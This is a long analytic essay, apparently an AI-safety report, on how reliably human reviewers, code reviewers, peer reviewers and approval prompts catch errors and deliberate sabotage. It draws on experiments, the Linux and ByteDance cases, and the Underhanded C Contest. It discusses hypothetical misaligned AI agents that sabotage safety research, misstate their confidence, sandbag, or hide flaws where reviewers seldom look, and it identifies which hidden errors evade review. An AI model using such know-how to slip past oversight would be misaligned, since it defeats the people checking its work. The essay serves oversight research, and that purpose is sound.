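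An example with invented numbers shows how the two fit together. The AI gives 100 answers with 95% confidence, and 95 of them are right. Someone glances at each and overrules 12, of which 2 are among the AI's five errors and 10 are among its correct answers. This person finishes with

95 − 10 + 2 = 87

right answers. Copying the AI would have produced 95, so over the whole hundred the person relied on it too little. But the person also let three of the five errors through, and anyone who looked only at those five would say that they relied on it too much.

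Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments arises because the researchers counted different things. Dratsch's radiologists and Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers look gullible on the items where the advice was wrong, while Agarwal's radiologists and fact-checkers look stubborn over a whole set of cases in which the AI was usually right. A reviewer can easily be both gullible and stubborn, and making reviewers generally more sceptical won't necessarily help. If the person in the example had overruled another 12 answers just as carelessly, they would have caught two more errors and rejected another 10 correct answers.

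Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the loss of effort in the fact-checking experiment did little harm to the quality of participants' own judgement. They had calibrated the AI's confidence estimates, so about 95% of statements rated 95% likely to be true were true, and it was often sensible to skip the search. The result is reassuring only if the AI reports its confidence honestly, which a misaligned model might not do. If people check less whenever a model sounds sure, they will be least likely to check its most confident errors, whether accidental or deliberate.

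The same difficulty affects the design that the researchers recommend, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. With an honest AI, this design is the most accurate, and the participants did improve accuracy somewhat on the uncertain statements. But no person would check the falsehoods that the AI presented with confidence. The design will become more tempting as models improve. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. By that estimate, a company has almost no reason to pay for human fact-checkers, except as protection against an AI that it has misjudged.

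### Judging an answer and searching for a flaw

All these experiments showed participants the wrong output directly, so nobody had to search for the error. The teachers had one mark to consider, and the doctors had one recommendation per patient. Most participants could in principle work out the right answer themselves. The teachers, for example, only needed to count the correct answers on a list.

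A researcher who reviews an AI agent's analysis has a different job. The conclusion may look perfectly plausible, and the flaw may be in one step out of dozens. To catch it, the reviewer has to look at the right step and then recognise that something is wrong with it:

chance of catching the flaw = chance of examining the faulty step × chance of recognising the fault once there

The experiments on advice mostly measure how well people recognise a fault. Say that an analysis has 40 steps and the reviewer has time to examine 10 of them closely. If the reviewer picks steps at random and recognises 60% of the faults they examine, they will catch the flaw

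0.25 × 0.6 = 15%

of the time. A good reviewer doesn't choose at random, of course, and will go first to the steps where mistakes are common or costly. That helps less if a saboteur can guess which steps those are.

The participants also saw wrong output far more often than most reviewers do. Every mark the teachers checked was wrong, as were half of the chatbot's puzzle answers and 12 of the 40 later mammogram suggestions. Anyone who kept count had good reason to be on guard. Both differences suggest that people would be worse at catching a rare flaw in a long piece of work than these participants were.

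There are also reasons to expect reviewers of long work to do better, because it gives them more to test than a single recommendation does. They can check whether the totals add up, or run the analysis again on different data to see whether a result changes. A code reviewer can run the code and write tests for any part that looks suspicious, while a doctor working from a written description of a patient has no comparable test to try.

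## Programmers reviewing code that contains planted flaws

In a code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program, usually before it becomes part of the product. The flaw in the safety-filter example was in the agent's code, so a colleague reviewing that code could have caught it, no matter how convincing the write-up was.

Code review began in the 1970s as a formal procedure in which programmers met to go through code together. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports that most organisations now use a lighter version, in which reviewers look at each change separately, when it suits them, and leave comments in a shared tool. This is quicker, but it lacks the structure that made the older inspections reliable, and the outcome is harder to predict.

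Approval of a code change shows that someone other than the author looked at it and was willing to accept it, but not how long that person spent or what they were looking for. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked roughly 180 developers which issues they focus on during review, and only 9 mentioned security. Once the survey had brought security up, 111 said that they always consider it. The first figure probably understates how many developers consider security, because people list whatever comes to mind first, and the second probably overstates it, because few would admit to ignoring security. An experiment gives a better idea of what reviewers do.

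### Telling reviewers what to look for

Braz, Aeberhard and their colleagues had 150 people review 160 lines of code that registered new users of a website. Most participants were professional software engineers, and 71% had at least three years' experience. The researchers had planted two security flaws. The code could leak users' passwords into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with an outdated method.

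Some participants received no instructions about security. The rest were told to look for security problems, and some of these also had a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, and the other had only the 7 relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
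| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

With both flaws counted together, the instruction raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, or roughly four and a half times, which is a very large improvement for one sentence. Braz and colleagues say it made reviewers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

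A company could instead add more reviewers. If each reviewer independently has a probability p of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

It would take four reviewers without the instruction to match one reviewer with it at catching the outdated method, and about 20 at catching the password leak. The estimate of 20 is very rough, since only one reviewer without the instruction found the leak. Both numbers are probably too low, because reviewers who work in similar ways tend to miss the same things.

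This instruction may have worked, when the flight simulator's "Verify" label did not, because it named a kind of problem that many of the reviewers already knew how to recognise. The reasons people gave for missing the flaws support this. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the password leak most often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. For the outdated method, the most common reason was a lack of knowledge, even among reviewers who had been told to look for security problems. Reviewers who didn't know the method was outdated could follow the instruction, examine the right lines and still miss the flaw.

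One uninstructed reviewer missed the outdated method partly because they assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". That assumption is reasonable in many companies, but if the later assessors assume that code review has already caught the obvious problems, nobody looks for them.

The checklists had no measurable effect beyond that of the instruction, even though both included items that pointed to the planted flaws. Each group had about 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

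Detection rates may be lower in everyday work. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, only 165 finished it, and those who stayed were probably more diligent than average. They also had only one change to review, and the researchers had asked them to take it seriously. But none of them knew the program, and a reviewer who has worked on a program for years may notice flaws that a newcomer would miss.

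### Experience and false alarms

Assigning important reviews to a company's most experienced programmers may not solve the problem. In an older experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Years of experience did not reliably predict success in the password experiment either. Reviewers who spent longer on the code were more likely to find the password leak, but this may only be because careful people take longer.

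Specialist knowledge may matter more than years of experience. While preparing their experiment, Braz and colleagues gave the code to two security engineers, and each found both flaws before reading the checklist. Two people are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the engineers knew they were looking for security problems.

Among the 30 hired developers, those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have just been quicker to object. Telling reviewers to look for security problems could also make them quicker to object, and a company that does this for every change might get many more false alarms along with the extra detections.

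Some reviewers cannot find a flaw even when they know it is there. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues describe, many developers who had missed a common security flaw found it after the researchers told them the code contained one, but 60 participants still could not find it.

These findings all concern security flaws, which are only one way to sabotage a program. A reviewer looking for leaked passwords has no particular reason to check whether an analysis has mixed up its two groups. For research code, it might work better to ask reviewers to look for anything that could reverse the result, and this would be easy to test. But that request is less specific, and it might be as useless as the "Verify" label.

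### Reviewing with an AI critic

A reviewer can also ask an AI model to look for flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's tests of this with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that it had trained to critique code. OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in short programs that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors then reviewed the programs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up.

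CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did a version of ChatGPT with no special training as a critic. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because contractors working alone wrote shorter reviews. They think the next most important reason was gaps in the contractors' knowledge, followed by the difficulty of some of the bugs. This result is more worrying than the one for the website code because these reviewers had plenty of time and were paid to find faults.

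Other contractors started with a CriticGPT critique that they could edit. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people working alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that a second contractor preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time. That is a modest advantage, since equally good reviews would be preferred half the time.

The assisted reviewers did not catch more of the serious problems than CriticGPT did alone. They mainly reduced the number of bugs that it had invented. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so their review protects well against the critic's false alarms but poorly against its oversights. The bugs that both missed resemble the errors of omission in the flight simulator.

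OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers the first had rated flawless.

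The gap between 24% and 6% suggests that the critic was good at directing attention to bad answers, but some of the gap may have come from people accepting false criticisms, and the comparison can't show how much. The 24% also means that about three-quarters of the critic's objections to these answers were mistaken or too minor to matter much.

OpenAI's critic is from an early generation of models, and today's models are far better at finding bugs. But McAleese and colleagues also warned that they had tested only short programs, and that real bugs can be spread across many lines and hard to explain. A better critic will also help little if it is misaligned and doesn't report sabotage, because the people working with it seem unlikely to find the sabotage themselves.

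### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who work with coding agents often do a quicker kind of review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user then approves or rejects the proposed action, sometimes hundreds of times a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate doesn't show it, because most of the commands are probably safe.

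Suppose users see 10,000 approval prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands, and reject 300. The approval rate would be 97% whether those 300 included all ten dangerous commands or none of them. A perfectly attentive user who rejected only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9%, more than real users do.

The same applies to Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Anthropic suggests, plausibly, that users scrutinise plans more closely than commands, but people may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. A plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

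Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI model checks each command in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

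| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or 5%, well below their overall rejection rate. Perhaps those commands looked less alarming than the rest.

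Auto mode also seems to raise few false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by employees' agents. But it allowed 17% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

The 13.6% figure may not be typical of real users. The testers were working in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default for most subscribers. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them fairly easy to catch. Subtle sabotage would more likely be hidden in ordinary-looking code, and a user might approve the command that runs it without reading the code.

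Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue and the rarity of dangerous commands could both explain the decline. The late group may also have contained more careless testers from the start, because people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. Shorter sessions wouldn't solve the problem, since even the early rate is poor.

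Some users don't review commands at all. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts to approve commands. This can be sensible in a sealed-off environment where the agent can't do much damage. Elsewhere, the user gives up even the small chance of catching a dangerous command.

### Errors that Linux reviewers had accepted

Experiments with planted flaws don't show how often experts accept bad code in their normal work. Some unusual evidence on this comes from Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Volunteers and company employees propose changes to its kernel, the core of the system, and experienced programmers called maintainers decide which to accept.

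Researchers at the University of Minnesota secretly sent Linux maintainers a few deliberately flawed changes as an experiment, and the maintainers rejected all of them. In response, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board organised a second review in 2021 of 435 changes from the university that had been accepted. These were ordinary contributions, so the review mostly measured honest errors that experts had missed.

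Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results.

| Result of the second review | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Wrong and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by a later change | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

If changes that someone had already fixed also count as flawed, the total is 64, or about 15% of the accepted changes. *Trust and the Linux kernel* (Kroah-Hartman, 2025) puts the share at about 20%, but the board's own counts don't support that. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, calls the overall quality of the university's work very poor.

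The university's work may not have been much worse than other contributors'. According to the same slides, 17% of changes to the kernel in 2021 were marked as fixes for earlier ones. If each fix repaired a different change, and the rate was steady from year to year, about one change in six would eventually need a fix. The comparison is rough, because some changes need several fixes and many flaws are never found. The university's changes were also mostly small repairs to obscure parts of the kernel, which may be easier to get right than new features. But the comparison suggests that expert reviewers regularly accept flawed work, even from contributors who aren't trying to deceive them.

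The 15% is not the share of flawed changes that reviewers missed, because that share also depends on how many flawed changes they rejected. The board's findings are consistent with a detection rate of 50%, if reviewers rejected 64 other flawed changes, or 90%, if they rejected 576.

By the time of the second review, other programmers had fixed 25 of the 64 flawed changes that had been accepted. The other 39 were still unfixed, some after as long as three years. Almost all the university's changes affected code that cleans up after an error. Such code seldom runs, so ordinary use was unlikely to expose the flaws. A saboteur would have good reason to target such code, although a flaw there may also do less harm because the code runs so rarely.

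The second review took 95 developers, by Kroah-Hartman's count. Like the reviewers in the password experiment, they had been told to be suspicious, and they found errors that the original reviewers had missed and several years of use had not revealed. This was feasible for 435 changes. It would be much harder for the nearly 80,000 that the kernel accepted in 2021, or for everything that an AI agent has written at a large company. A company that discovered sabotage by an agent might still have to try to review all the code that agent had written.

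### When honest errors look deliberate

The Linux case also provides some rare evidence about attribution. The maintainers who rejected the deliberately flawed changes treated at least some of them as honest mistakes and suggested fixes. Their detection rate was perfect in the handful of cases tested, but their attribution rate was probably close to zero.

After the experiment became public, some maintainers made the opposite mistake of treating unintentional flaws as deliberate. In April 2021, Kroah-Hartman suspected that a new batch of poor-quality changes from the university was another experiment, but the university's researchers said it wasn't. Later that month, he wrote in a notice that changes from the university's addresses had been submitted in bad faith. Kees Cook (2021), a member of the advisory board, later agreed that the wording should have distinguished intentional flaws from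 changes that were "unintentionally flawed".

The maintainers seem to have learned very little about intent from the code itself. They judged similar errors as innocent or suspicious depending on whether they trusted the authors. A company might overcorrect in the same way with an AI agent. After one confirmed case of sabotage, every bug in the agent's past work might look deliberate.

Kroah-Hartman says that Linux maintainers trust contributors to be there to fix their mistakes, not to get everything right. This rule is sensible for honest people, but it offers less protection against a saboteur, who can earn trust by helping with ordinary bugs. The attacker who inserted a backdoor into the widely used XZ Utils software earned trust this way.

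### The Underhanded C Contest

The errors in the second Linux review were almost all honest. The Underhanded C Contest shows what programmers can do when they try to make malicious code look innocent. Scott Craver, then at Binghamton University, first organised it in 2005, and it ran most years until 2015. (C is the programming language in which most of the Linux kernel is written.)

Each year, the Underhanded C Contest set a simple data-processing task. Entrants had to write a program that appeared to do the task but secretly did something harmful, such as miscounting votes. Craver (2015) explains in *2014 Winners* that the code should be as clear and innocent-looking as possible, and that the main aim was for it to pass inspection by other programmers. The 2015 contest, sponsored by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, set a problem in nuclear weapons verification. Craver (2016) reports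 in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* that it drew more than 40 entries, all of high quality.

The organisers judged the entries and published a winner and runners-up. An ordinary programming mistake suited the contest's aims because it looked like the code reviewers read every day, so they were less likely to notice it. If they did notice it, they could easily believe that the author had slipped up. Strange or needlessly complicated code would have invited questions even from someone who didn't understand what it did.

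The contest shows that skilled people can write harmful code that looks innocent, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers would catch such code. The judges knew that every entry was malicious, whereas an ordinary reviewer expects honest work. The published winners were also the best of many attempts. If an ordinary reviewer would have caught 38 out of 40 entries, the organisers would still have had two impressive programs to publish, and readers might have concluded that code review was hopeless.

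A failed entry also carried no penalty for its author. A company that caught an AI model in 38 of 40 attempts at sabotage would probably not let it continue, even if reviewers took the first few for honest mistakes.

### Countermeasures to deceptive code

David Wheeler, a software security specialist, studied several contests of this kind for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020), he found that many entries exploited a fairly small number of issues and often relied on mistakes that programmers already make by accident. That is encouraging, because a tool that catches accidental mistakes should often catch deliberate ones of the same kind.

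Wheeler suggests simple, widely available tools. Some programs rewrite code in a standard layout, others analyse it and warn about suspicious constructions, and some editors show different parts of it in different colours. Wheeler tested a small set of countermeasures on the entries to a 2004 contest about counting votes, and concluded that a few simple measures could significantly reduce the risk.

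This is an early result. Wheeler tested the countermeasures on the same entries he had studied to choose them, so they may work less well on new ones. Measures that depend on a person noticing something are also fragile. Wheeler opened one deceptive program in an editor whose colours should have revealed the deception, but he did not notice the difference in colour, even though he knew the program was deceptive.

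Contests can still help improve the tools. Wheeler describes one for Solidity, a language for writing contracts that run on a blockchain. Solidity's developers studied the entries, then changed the language and its tools to make similar deceptions harder.

Cryptography was an exception to the pattern of familiar mistakes. Many winners of a cryptography contest exploited highly technical weaknesses, and Wheeler concluded that specialists need to review such code in depth. The same is probably true of AI research code. Automatic tools can warn about constructions that programmers often get wrong, but code that compares the wrong two groups may contain nothing unusual. A reviewer has to know what the experiment was supposed to measure in order to catch that error.

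## Scientists reviewing papers that contain planted errors

A flaw in research code can do more damage once the result is published, because people who never see the code rely on that result. Suppose a team reports that a new test shows when an AI model is lying. Other teams use the test to compare training methods, and a company uses their comparisons to decide which model to release. If the test doesn't work, the later results are wrong too, and reviewers who see only the later papers may not find the error.

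Safety research is an obvious target for a misaligned model, since a false result could make the model itself look safe. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. This is reassuring about how inclined those models are to sabotage research, but it doesn't show how many attempts other scientists would notice.

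Scientific papers usually go through peer review, in which a few researchers from the same field read a paper and advise the editors whether to publish it. Medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them manuscripts with planted errors.

### Experiments at medical journals

In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented report of a trial in which a drug relieved migraine. The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a real paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. Sara Schroter and colleagues later ran a larger experiment at the *BMJ* with three altered papers, and in 2008 they described which errors the reviewers found. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the number of reviewers for each of those papers.

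| Experiment | Reviewers who replied | Planted errors | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt (1998) | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | about 3.4 of the major errors |
| Godlee (1998) | 221 | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter (2008) | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors |

A typical reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. In Godlee's experiment, no reviewer found more than five of the eight errors, and 16% found none. In Baxt's experiment, 68% of reviewers missed that the results did not support the paper's conclusions, the error that matters most to anyone who reads only the summary.

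These averages probably understate what reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of the *BMJ* reviewers recalled describing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted. That reviewer would have scored three out of eight despite having done the job well.

Reviewers can also block a bad paper without finding everything wrong with it. In Baxt's experiment, 117 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation advised rejection, although those 117 found only 39% of the major errors. This gives less protection against a saboteur who plants only one error. A reviewer with a 34% chance of finding each of ten independent errors will find at least one about 98% of the time, but if there is only one error, the same reviewer will miss it about two-thirds of the time.

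### Blinding and training

Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers would find more errors if they didn't know who had written the paper, or if they had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. Reviewers in one group didn't know they were in a study, and they did about as well as the others, so being in an experiment doesn't seem to have made people much more careful.

Reviewers who didn't know who wrote the paper were less likely to recommend rejection, though the result was borderline. It is hard to say what any of this means for work by AI, but it fits the small effect of the "AI" label on the Greek teachers' marks, and it gives little reason to expect that hiding an agent's name from reviewers would help them find its errors.

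*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared untrained reviewers with reviewers who had attended a workshop or worked through a training package at home. On the next paper they reviewed, the two trained groups found an average of about three of the nine major errors, while the untrained group found about two. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes changes to peer review, notes in its summary of the trial that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so they may have found more errors partly because they had become harsher in general.

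*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that *BMJ* reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper whether or not they had been trained. It pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring, and found no overall effect on the quality of reviewers' reports. The estimate is imprecise, and writing a good report is not quite the same as finding errors. Still, the one-sentence security instruction in the password experiment had a much larger effect than a day or so of training had here, perhaps because people received it just before they read the code. An organisation might do better to tell reviewers what to look for before each review than to train them once.

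### What extra reviewers add

Journals usually ask more than one person. If each reviewer independently finds a given major error with probability 0.3, which is close to the rate in these experiments, the probability that three reviewers all miss it is

(1 − 0.3)³ = 0.343.

Three reviewers would then catch about two-thirds of the major errors. That estimate is too high, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. At the *BMJ*, the error that reviewers noticed most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection found it. The overall average was about 30%, so they must have found many of the other errors considerably less often.

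Suppose a reviewer has a 55% chance of finding each easy error and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. If half the errors are easy and half are hard, the average detection rate is still 30%.

| | One reviewer misses it | Three miss it | Ten miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error equally hard | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| Easy error | 45% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| Hard error | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| Average of easy and hard | 70% | 47% | 30% |

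Extra reviewers mostly find the same easy errors again. The simple calculation predicts that ten reviewers would miss 3% of errors, but in this example they miss 30%, and nearly all of the missed errors are hard ones. Honest authors make both easy and hard errors, but a saboteur who could tell them apart would make only hard ones, and three reviewers would miss 86% of those.

### References to papers that do not exist

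AI has recently made invented references much more common. Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, with believable titles and authors. Reviewers can catch these errors without special knowledge, but they need the patience to search for each reference.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked for hallucinated citations in all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Twenty papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 contained at least one, including 3.7% of papers at the most recent conference. The researchers confirmed each case by hand and gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so the true numbers are probably higher.

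Two analyses of NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, produced quite different figures. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, listed 100 confirmed hallucinations in about 50 of the 4,841 scanned papers (roughly 1%). At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. One paper cited work by "Firstname Lastname and Others". GPTZero sells the tool that found these errors, so it had a reason to publicise them, but anyone can check its list.

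Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimated that about one NeurIPS paper in twenty had at least two likely fabricated references. That is about five times GPTZero's figure, even though it excludes papers with only one. The estimates probably differ partly because GPTZero published only 100 of the hundreds of fabrications it reported finding, whereas Russinovich and colleagues counted likely cases.

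ACL, one of the three language conferences, checked the final versions of papers it had accepted for 2026 and found more than 100 that cited non-existent work. It rejected them and later decided that their authors would have to go through the normal resubmission process. Reviewers had already caught many other papers with invented references, but nobody has published how many bad references they stopped. These counts therefore don't give a detection rate, for the same reason that the flawed Linux changes didn't.

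Reviewers often don't check references, which is understandable because a paper may have 40 of them and most are fine. A program can look them all up, and Russinovich and colleagues put the cost at about 4 cents per paper, or around $200 for all of NeurIPS. People still need to check what the program flags. ICLR (2026), another large AI conference, used such a system on its submissions and found that it raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The organisers rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had examined it.

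A fabricated reference doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong. Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, asks what one implies about the rest of the paper. A fabricated reference shows that the authors didn't check it, which is some reason to wonder what else they didn't check. It is a poor guide to intent, or even to whether an AI was responsible. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can unknowingly copy a bad reference from a search engine or reference manager.

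Reviewers may also leave the reading to an AI, so an editor who receives three reviews can't assume that three people read the paper. The organisers of ICML 2026, a third large AI conference, found that 398 reviewers had broken its rules on using language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers those reviewers had submitted.

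### Judging research that an AI proposes

Reviewers of research proposals have less evidence to judge, because there are no results yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

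Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement after discussion was no better overall, at 49%, but it was 68% for the minority of judgements in which a researcher then felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues built their test using only these confident judgements, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

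On those pairs, they estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, and almost none of the others scored significantly above chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points.

The 77% measures how often people agreed with each other, not how often they detected errors. It covers only comparisons that the researchers had selected for being clear, and nobody knows which of the proposals would have led to better research. The time limits may have lowered agreement, since researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time would presumably help with the 17% of disagreements that arose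 because someone had misread a proposal, but less with the 23% in which researchers expected different things to work.

People judging AI-proposed research should therefore put little weight on one person's mild preference. It makes sense to have several people score proposals separately, discuss them, and take notice mainly when someone is still strongly confident afterward. A second AI model is not yet a good substitute for any of these people. If a misaligned model proposed plausible but unproductive projects, reviewers who disliked them would probably find colleagues who disagreed, and everyone would attribute the disagreement to taste. Proposing such projects would be a kind of sandbagging on safety research, which Anthropic assesses in its own models.

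Careful reviewers also can't choose a project that the agent left out. If it offers three weak proposals, even a reviewer with perfect judgement can only pick the least weak. Researchers who write down their own ideas before reading the agent's can compare the two.

### What reading cannot reveal

In the medical experiments, reviewers could in principle have found every planted error by reading, such as a trial that assigned patients unfairly or a conclusion that didn't follow from the results. Many other errors don't show up in the text. If the agent's code swaps the results with and without the safety filter, its write-up can still describe a sensible method, report numbers that add up and draw a conclusion that follows from them. Reviewers also can't tell from reading whether someone ran ten analyses and reported only the most convenient one, or whether an experiment took place.

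Someone has to redo part of the work to catch such errors. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this, which would affect the swapped groups differently.

| Check | What the checker does | Would it reveal the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Runs the original code on the original data | No, because the code swaps the groups again |
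| Reproduction | Writes new code to analyse the original data | Yes, if the data have the right labels |
| Replication | Runs the experiment again and collects new data | Yes, unless the checker reuses the faulty code |

That paper's history shows why reproducing the numbers isn't enough. One audit overturned a preliminary analysis. A second reproduced all the main numbers exactly but found that a data-processing program did not cover what it was supposed to.

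Even a full replication can repeat a mistake in the design. If the test questions for the safety filter are nothing like real users' dangerous requests, a new run will produce the same misleading result. And a failed replication doesn't show why the first result was wrong. The cause could be chance, a small difference in the set-up, an honest bug or sabotage, so someone still has to check the original code.

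Replication is also expensive, and most organisations could afford to repeat only some of their experiments. Suppose a company repeats one experiment in ten, chosen at random after the agent has finished. If the agent tampered with five experiments, there would be a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of them was repeated, but only a 10% chance if it tampered with one. If a model is likely to sabotage only the few results that matter most, the company should repeat those first and choose some of the rest at random. The original agent should not repeat its own experiments, since it could make the same error again.

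## Trusted people who sabotaged from within

In the peer-review experiments, the planted errors did not change and nobody defended them. A saboteur working as a colleague can offer an innocent explanation for a fault or misdirect the search for it. The evidence on how long such sabotage can continue comes from real cases, and two recent ones involve software.

### An intern at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with colleagues' attempts to train AI models. He had been on the team for three years, longer than any other intern. Tian admits that he interfered, but he and his former colleagues disagree about how much. The Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 published three accounts in its article *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026).

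| Account | Duration | What he interfered with |
|---|---|---|
| Tian, in an October 2026 podcast | About ten days | One other intern's programs, about five times |
| ByteDance's notice to staff, November 2024 | June to July 2024 | Training runs for a team research project |
| Statement backed by five former colleagues, October 2026 | March to July 2024 | Two projects and a shared computing cluster |

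According to the former colleagues, training runs on a video project broke down every day or two at first, and later could not last three hours. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle kept watch around the clock and held handover meetings every morning and evening. Tian joined the troubleshooting group and attended its meetings, and nobody suspected him. Some engineers began to doubt their own technical judgement.

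They had good reason to look for ordinary faults first. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a project with 1,000 chips would break down

419 / 54 × 1,000 / 16,384 ≈ 0.47 times a day,

or about once every two days. The video project started with roughly as many chips as Tian's own project, which had upwards of a thousand. Its early failures therefore came about as often as one would expect if nobody was interfering. Only the later ones were far too frequent, and by then the team had spent weeks treating the problem as a technical one.

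凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the team found the cause by chance on 30 July, when someone investigating a failed run noticed altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day, a colleague found files in Tian's personal directory that the team concluded he had used to disrupt training. The engineers had seen the symptoms for months, but they had a suspect almost as soon as they found a change that nobody had a legitimate reason to make.

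Tian's colleagues may have missed an earlier warning sign. By their account, another project trained badly in March until its author replaced a component that came from Tian with a fresh copy. That solved the problem, and nobody considered sabotage.

The colleagues also accuse Tian of presenting an existing open-source model as the one he was training. Team members tested it daily for months, and project leaders tried it several times. If this is true, regular use did not reveal that it was the wrong model. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网 published its article.

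### What the interference cost

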